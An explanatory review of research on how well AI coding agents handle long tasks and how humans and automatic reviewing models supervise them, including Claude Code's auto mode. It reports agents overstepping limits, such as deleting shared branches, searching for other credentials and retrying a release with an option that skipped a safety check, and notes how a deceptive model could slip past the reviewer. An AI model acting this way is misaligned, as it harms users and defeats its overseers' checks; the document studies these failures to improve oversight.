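Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and tested ten open-weight models on them in 23,392 runs. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. The study didn't include the leading proprietary models. In the simpler of two agent setups, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

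They conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts, but their calculation treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as only four times as long as the short ones. When task length is measured in human time, success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard would imply. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the short tasks and 80% of the very long ones, which take at least 24 times as long. With a constant hazard, it would have completed at most 17% of the very long tasks.

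The decline also depended heavily on the type of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need four to eight tool calls, while a coding task of similar length might need 15 to 25. The number of steps that depend on each other may therefore predict failure better than the time a person needs for the task.

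Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, set the number of steps directly. Nine models, most of them from 2024, did synthetic tasks such as updating account balances and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

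Mittal describes the decline as a "geometric law", in which success on a task of H steps is r^H, where r is the reliability per step. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, this formula fit better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But other results in the paper don't fit it. At the average reliability of 0.61, the formula gives about 2% success over eight steps, while Mittal projects 42%. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains, so the formula would give about 76% at 16 steps, but the model completed only 13%. Average accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so at least some of these agents became less reliable as they went on.

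### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues investigated why accuracy falls during a run. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to add the numbers for a series of words and report the running total after each word. Because the instructions specified every step, the models didn't have to plan. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, released in 2025, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error.

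The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, so they could choose how many were wrong. When the history was completely correct, the smaller models still became less accurate by the hundredth step, probably because of the length of the text, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But models of every size became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased.

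"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't have this problem. Qwen3 with thinking turned on was equally accurate at the hundredth step whether its earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Most leading agents now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in them, though adding up numbers is a very simple test. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks that were more realistic, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures involved something similar, such as an agent repeating an action that had already failed.

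Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the compounding formula leaves out. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that the number of steps a model could chain together was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well even though their chains were only moderately long.

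### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided a task into the smallest possible pieces. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, models could reliably solve it with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

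The researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

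If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, the chance that it wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

where v is the required lead. With 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. Without voting, an error would occur about once in a thousand. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra votes.

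Larger pieces make voting more expensive because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. Meyerson and colleagues give a formula for this cost. If each move is 99.9% accurate and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, splitting a task into pieces of 100 moves costs about 10% more than splitting it into single moves. Pieces of 1,000 moves cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and pieces of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the cost of repeating the strategy in each call, so the cheapest piece might be somewhat longer than one move.

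Voting also requires the model to make different mistakes each time. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. This may be one reason Sinha and colleagues found that voting hardly helped a Gemma 3 model keep its running total.

The puzzle is also much easier to divide than most work. The researchers supplied the strategy, and a short program could have solved the puzzle without a language model. Nobody has a list of a million small steps for building the clinic's website, and two correct versions of its booking form would rarely match exactly. Automated tests could replace voting there, but only for requirements that someone has written tests for.

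### When cutting up a task helps

Splitting up a task clearly reduces the risk if something checks each piece and the agent can redo the ones that fail. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of writing each of the clinic website's 80 half-hour functions correctly. Its chance of getting all 80 right on the first attempt is 45%. If tests catch every failure and the agent can retry each failed function once, again with a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 80 right rises to 99%. If the tests catch only half the failures, it rises to about 67%. Judging by METR's repeated runs, the chance of success on a second attempt would probably be lower than on the first.

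Dividing a task without checking each part may add instructions without making success more likely. Khanal and colleagues argue that splitting very long tasks into short ones, and restarting the agent for each, could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to 93%. They didn't test this, and 93% is the agent's chance of completing one short task. If a two-hour task were split into 24 five-minute tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, and nobody caught the failures, the agent would complete all 24 only 17% of the time. The real figure might be higher, because parts of a long task could be easier than separate short tasks, but the agent already completes the whole task 80% of the time.

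A fresh start can even make things worse if the agent loses information it needs. When Mittal shortened the history available to models but kept the number of steps the same, success fell more steeply as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with their running total. Their models lasted longer when given only the most recent steps, because they needed only the latest total and were exposed to fewer of their old mistakes. Building a website usually depends more on earlier steps than adding numbers does. An agent working on the reminders may need the reason it chose, two days earlier, to store appointments in a certain way.

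Notes don't reliably solve this problem. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a scratchpad for important observations, but it improved none of the ten models' results on long tasks and made six models' results worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models. Giving a model a list of the codes it had already seen partly reduced its errors in recognizing repeats, but when the model received the rules again before each step, these errors appeared in every run within 25 steps. Irrelevant text before each step made the model lose count. Whether notes help therefore depends on what the agent keeps, and adding more can make results worse.

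Smaller pieces aren't always more reliable, even when the agent keeps its full history. Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of additions and varied how many the model received per turn. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very small or very large turns and badly with sizes in between.

For the clinic's website, it is sensible to restart the agent after a feature has passed its tests, when it can carry forward the working code and a short record of design decisions. Restarting early makes more sense if the history is full of failed attempts at the same problem, and less if the agent has just spent hours learning how the code works. Software can save the work, run the tests and restart the agent without involving the owner. The owner could then delegate all 40 hours at once while the agent works in half-hour pieces, except where a check depends on something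 only the owner can decide.

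## Experiments with people who supervise agents

In experiments, people have often missed half or more of an agent's errors, whereas the cost model starts by assuming a reviewer who catches every failure. Researchers have tested people who step in on the agent's plan, on each action, or only on the finished result. Supervision can fail when subgoals are very small, because people get so many requests that they stop reading them, and when subgoals are very large, because people haven't followed the work closely enough to judge it.

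### Checking the plan or each step

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to do six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, one action at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the tasks came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The table gives the share of correct results in each group.

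| What people could change | All six tasks | Exchange currency | Set alarms | Plan a trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences are small enough to be chance, but the results for individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent made only one of them. People had to edit the plan to fix this, and few managed it. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only people who checked its actions could help. The alarm plan was also correct, and people who edited it sometimes made it worse.

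So people can correct an error only if they step in at a point where they can see it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, also notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. The clinic's owner might notice that a plan for the website leaves out cancellations, but wouldn't see from the plan that the agent later sends the reminders in the wrong time zone.

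Taking part in the agent's work didn't make people better at judging whether to trust its plans. Gaole He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted an answer as right if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half the answers were right in every group. When the plan was flawed and people couldn't edit it, only 3% to 21% distrusted it, perhaps because the plans looked plausible. People who took part in both planning and execution also reported more mental effort.

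Current agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did. More tasks may therefore resemble the alarm task, where the plan needs little correction and a person's edits can make it worse.

Newer systems let people and agents share the planning. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together and divide up its steps. Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a user study in which three participants were disappointed that the agent ignored their changes to the plan, so being able to edit a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the edits.

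In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use the same system. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could read a record of every step the agent took. Participants found this record long and repetitive.

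The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, another twelve people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

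### Approving one action at a time

A request for approval usually shows only the next action, but the reason to refuse it may lie in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to someone who didn't see the earlier step.

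Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each participant saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
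| The same information, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't preregister their analysis. But information about earlier steps seems to help a lot, and reading it takes time. At 39 seconds per action, the owner who approves a thousand actions while an agent builds the clinic's website would spend almost 11 hours on approvals, more than a quarter of the time the whole project would take by hand.

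People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, although they had just 12 to judge. Even a reviewer who isn't tired can therefore miss unsafe requests when work is split into very small pieces, because each piece contains too little of the evidence.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer approval requests lead to better decisions. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or block every action, and blocked 60% of those seven. Another group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven, and blocked 54% of the seven.

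A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each member saw about 11 requests, but the group blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. Members could have forbidden actions outright, but 81% of their rules required the agent to ask. When it asked about one of the seven actions, they approved the action two thirds of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them.

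Some approvals in this study weren't mistakes. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but many people might welcome. Still, the group with the most requests blocked the most, the opposite of what we would expect if the requests had tired people. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

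Most of the evidence for fatigue comes from everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions had run under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so high approval rates in real products don't necessarily reflect trust.

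### Judging finished work

Larger subgoals can save a lot of human time. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students program with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they worked, and with OpenHands, an agent that could write and run code by itself. With the agent, the students got 35% more of the tasks right and spent about half as much time, but they had trouble understanding what it had done.

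In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of gap lets errors through. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks, each to write one Python function with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

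Participants went beyond running the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. More specific checks could expose the defect. For example, one function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds, so testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have given a balance other than zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks and recognized what it meant in 30. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and less than 6 on the others.

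In the cost model, a catch rate of about 40% would raise human time to about 23 minutes per hour of work, compared with 8.9 for a perfect reviewer, if the 16-hour agent's missed failures each take ten hours to repair. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday work, because the researchers chose defects that the tests would miss, and participants readily noticed failures that the tests did show.

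Experts also miss many errors in much larger work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes trials in which scientific reviewers read papers with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only a little. People wrote these papers, so the trials show that large finished work is hard to judge even when no AI is involved.

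Bigger mistakes are easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted. They caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. But they often left their own ratings unchanged after noticing a problem.

These results fit older research on automation. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task and found that people who had relied on automation were less aware of the situation and slower to decide after the automation failed. Researchers call this being "out of the loop".

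A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system went from analyzing information to choosing actions. An owner who gives an agent single commands still chooses the actions, but handing over whole features leaves most of those choices to the agent. These results therefore suggest that owners would supervise the larger pieces less well.

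### Whether a middle size is best

The best evidence for medium-sized subgoals comes from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which intermediate checks saved people time. Of the 48 participants, 39 also preferred these checks to a single one at the end. But no group had to check every step. The researchers compared that option only in simulations, so the experiment provides little evidence about it.

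*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did include both extremes. In it, 18 people analyzed data with three versions of an AI tool. One version stopped after every step, one stopped after each of three phases (assumptions, plan and code), and one did the whole task before the user could respond. People felt more in control with the first two versions, but the researchers found no difference in success or completion time. With so few participants, they could have missed a moderate difference.

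To find the best subgoal size, researchers would need to plant comparable errors in pieces of work that range from minutes to days, and count how many of the errors people catch. There seems to be no such experiment with human reviewers. The closest result, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), is for AI reviewers. The best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a code change and 64.2% of those they had found afterward. The AI reviewers did worse on larger and more varied changes.

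Some evidence also suggests that each handover takes a fixed amount of mental effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using AI to help understand code increased people's workload by roughly the same amount whether the code was short or long. The researchers attribute the increase to people having to manage the AI as well as read the code. If delegating works the same way, an owner who hands over 80 functions makes this extra effort 80 times, compared with five times for an owner who hands over five features.

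The experiments don't establish a best middle size. They show both kinds of failure, but these don't fall consistently at opposite ends of the size scale. Programmers missed defects in single functions, and people approved unsafe actions before they could have become tired. The size of a piece may matter less than whether the reviewer can see the relevant history and knows what to test.

### Experts who supervise for months

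People in a short, paid experiment have little reason to care about the result. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. The clinic's owner would lose patients over a bad booking system and so might check more carefully, but running the clinic would leave less time for checking.

Experience with an agent might make supervisors better or worse at catching its mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though part of this may have been practice. But an obvious failure by the agent seemed to put participants on guard only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The latter result comes from just six people, so it is only a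 hint of how months of mostly correct work might affect a supervisor's attention.

Experiments also tend to give participants an agent that somebody else has set up. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that working developers do part of their supervision before the agent starts, by limiting what it may do and planning the work with it. Someone who has done this may know better where to look for errors than a participant who has just been given the agent.

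*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes human supervision of agents doing real scientific work. In three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the worker agents introduced. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A person who catches few errors may therefore still be useful if the agents would have missed those errors.

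*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review records over a much longer period, from early 2024 to June 2026, in public software projects for AI research. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes written without detectable AI help, and a somewhat smaller share of those written with it. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without detectable AI help and to 36% for changes with it. Reviewers may be paying less attention, though they would also write fewer comments if the code had improved or if AI reviewers had already caught the problems.

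## Permission modes in agent tools and how well automatic approval works

People tire of approving every action, so companies that make coding agents now let users replace most approval requests with fixed rules, technical barriers or the judgment of a second AI model.

### From approving every action to approving none

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. Users can combine these with lists of rules and with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. The table shows the main options and what the clinic's owner would still have to approve while the agent builds email reminders.

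| Setting | What runs without a person's approval | What the owner still approves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Edits and most commands |
| Allowed commands | Also any command on the user's list | Edits and unlisted commands |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file operations in the project folder | Installing software, sending a test email |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | The plan, before any edits |
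| Sandbox | Routine work inside the barrier | Internet access, changes outside the project |
| Auto | Whatever a second model allows | Usually nothing |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

The list of allowed commands can also act as a strict limit when Claude Code runs in a mode for unattended scripts, which refuses anything that would otherwise need approval. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can store its rules with the code so that every developer works under the same rules.

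Plan mode doesn't fit neatly into this order. Claude normally can't edit anything until the user accepts its plan, but the user can then let it carry out the whole plan in auto mode.

A sandbox limits what the agent can do, while the other settings determine when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the operating system enforces these limits on every command Codex runs, so the user doesn't have to approve each low-risk one. An agent that can edit only the website's folder may break the booking form, but it can't delete the clinic's tax records.

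Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated systems. Even in this mode, Claude Code normally stops to ask before running a command it recognizes as deleting something like the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, it blocks the command and the agent continues with other work.

### Current defaults in three tools

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic has since extended this default to all plans for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripts still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The clinic's owner might therefore still have to choose auto mode.

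Codex starts in a sandbox, and a person approves exceptions. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends this "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks. In this mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the folder. The desktop app also has two looser modes, which users must first enable in the settings. In one, a model reviews the exceptions. The other gives Codex full access to the computer.

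Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has also removed two older options: the "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set, and a shortcut that ran Codex in the sandbox without approvals.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has an auto mode that runs commands on the user's allowlist and sends the rest to a reviewing model. If the model can't safely approve a command, a person decides. Claude Code and Codex instead normally return a refusal to the agent, so it can try another approach and keep working while the user is away.

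### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the design. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would keep the riskiest commands from being reviewed.
2. Reading and ordinary edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, since the user can inspect the edits later and undo them. Edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, don't get this exemption.
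3. A reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, considers almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and work that Claude delegates to another agent. In this first stage, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
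5. If the model still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans the files and pages and warns Claude if something looks suspicious.

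The reviewing model doesn't see Claude's messages or the results of its tool calls, so if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the model can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or invented it. But when Anthropic tried adding this information, the model became worse at judging overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the model missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

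According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex, by contrast, sees relevant results as well as actions and can look up missing information. The reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Codex stops its current turn after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row or 10 of the last 50.

### Overeager actions

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for honest mistakes and overeager actions, where the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve. Its internal log contains several examples:

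- A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in version control. Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.
- A user said "cancel my job". Claude searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, without knowing whose it was.
- After a login error, Claude began searching through settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.
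- A safety check stopped Claude from releasing some software, and Claude tried again with an option that skipped the check.

In each case, the instruction left a choice open or Claude met an obstacle. A larger subgoal usually involves more open choices and more obstacles. If an owner asks for one calendar function, Claude may have little reason to look for another password, but a week's work on the website could involve the email provider, the payment service and the patient database.

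Larger subgoals also make it harder to judge what the user has consented to. Anthropic tells the reviewing model to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A user who requests a single command has named the action, but when the request is "build the booking website", the reviewing model has to infer which of many possible actions the user would accept.

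### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic tested the reviewing model on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

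The second stage reverses about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. This trade-off is probably necessary for long tasks. An agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 ordinary actions if 8.5% were wrongly blocked, compared with about 5,000 if 0.4% were. At the lower rate, a clinic website that needs a thousand actions would run into about four wrongful blocks, and Claude can often find another way without help. Wrongful blocks probably cluster, so an agent could still get three in a row much sooner than these averages suggest.

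The 17% figure is much less certain than the others. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 actions, with a standard error of

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 52) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The interval for the synthetic leaks is only 4.4% to 7.3%. Anthropic would need about 600 real overeager actions to measure their miss rate to within three percentage points.

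If an agent attempts two overeager actions while building the clinic's website, the chance that at least one gets through is 31% at the measured miss rate, with a confidence interval of 17% to 51%. The real range is wider because the 52 actions weren't a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

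In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the model's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. When users want a risky action, they can avoid some of these errors by naming the action and its target.

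OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions in a test reported by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The test cases were synthetic, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or work inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

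### What the 93% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rates don't measure how often users approve actions they should have rejected, since most requests concern harmless actions.

If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless actions they don't want. A careless user might refuse 70 requests at random and catch fewer than one of the dangerous ones on average. Both users approve 93% of requests, so an approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully requests are reviewed. The same applies to OpenAI's reviewing model, which approves 99.1% of the real requests it gets.

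Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. People may pay more attention to plans, but a plan for the clinic's booking system also contains more to disagree with than a request to run its tests, so even a perfectly attentive owner would probably reject plans more often.

### How auto mode compares with human approval

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 cases (89%).

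Auto mode also blocked all but six of the commands that the testers refused, so having the testers review every action as well would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports approval fatigue, which Yan's experiment with 18 requests was too short to test. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

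The testers were not risking their own data, so they may have been less careful than a clinic owner protecting patient records. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers whose only task was to judge requests refused between 45% and 76% of the unsafe ones. So 13.6% may be a fair estimate for people who approve requests while thinking about something else, but it is too low for people who are looking for danger.

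Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer would have to catch more than 83% of overeager actions to do better than the first version of auto mode on Anthropic's test. Some experts who know the system well might manage this, though probably not for a thousand actions in a row.

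Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevents, because both percentages cover only flagged sessions and users may choose a different mode for risky work.

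Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewing model's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the model. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, 10 times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded, though with only 72 scenarios, the result is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar ones. Even without a reviewing model, the injections succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection seems to come from the models themselves.

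In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) responds to the announcement and accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would also limit the damage from any action the reviewing model misses.

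### Why fewer approvals lead to larger tasks

A permission mode affects which task sizes are practical, though it doesn't set the size of a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that people who must approve each action can't start a large task and walk away.

The cost model shows part of the effect. Approvals take time during every attempt, so they act like extra review. The table assumes a 16-hour time horizon, six-minute instructions, six minutes of ordinary review per hour of work, and, in Manual mode, a thousand approvals over the 40-hour project. Ten seconds is the earlier guess for a quick approval, and 39 seconds is the median time when volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had a full log to read.

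| Approvals | Best subgoal size | Human time per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 hours | 8.9 minutes |
| 10 seconds each | 3.4 hours | 13.8 minutes |
| 39 seconds each | 2.4 hours | 27.5 minutes |

Careful approval roughly triples the human time and makes smaller pieces worthwhile. These figures exclude any harm that careful approval would prevent, so they don't show that dropping it is worth the risk.

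Having to stay nearby is probably a bigger burden than the clicking. If the agent could build the website in eight hours of running time, a thousand requests would mean about one every half minute. If the owner left for lunch, the agent would stop almost immediately and wait for approval.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference between the default mode and Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in the default mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, leaving three interruptions. At the same rates, a 1,000-action project would stop about 72 times with human approval and less than once on average with Auto-review.

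Companies that use auto mode report such changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code changes in the morning. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This figure doesn't show that each change is larger, and people who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive.

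Too many approval requests can also lead people to work less safely. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when tired users give an agent far more access than it needs. For someone who would otherwise turn off every check, auto mode makes large tasks safer without adding many interruptions.

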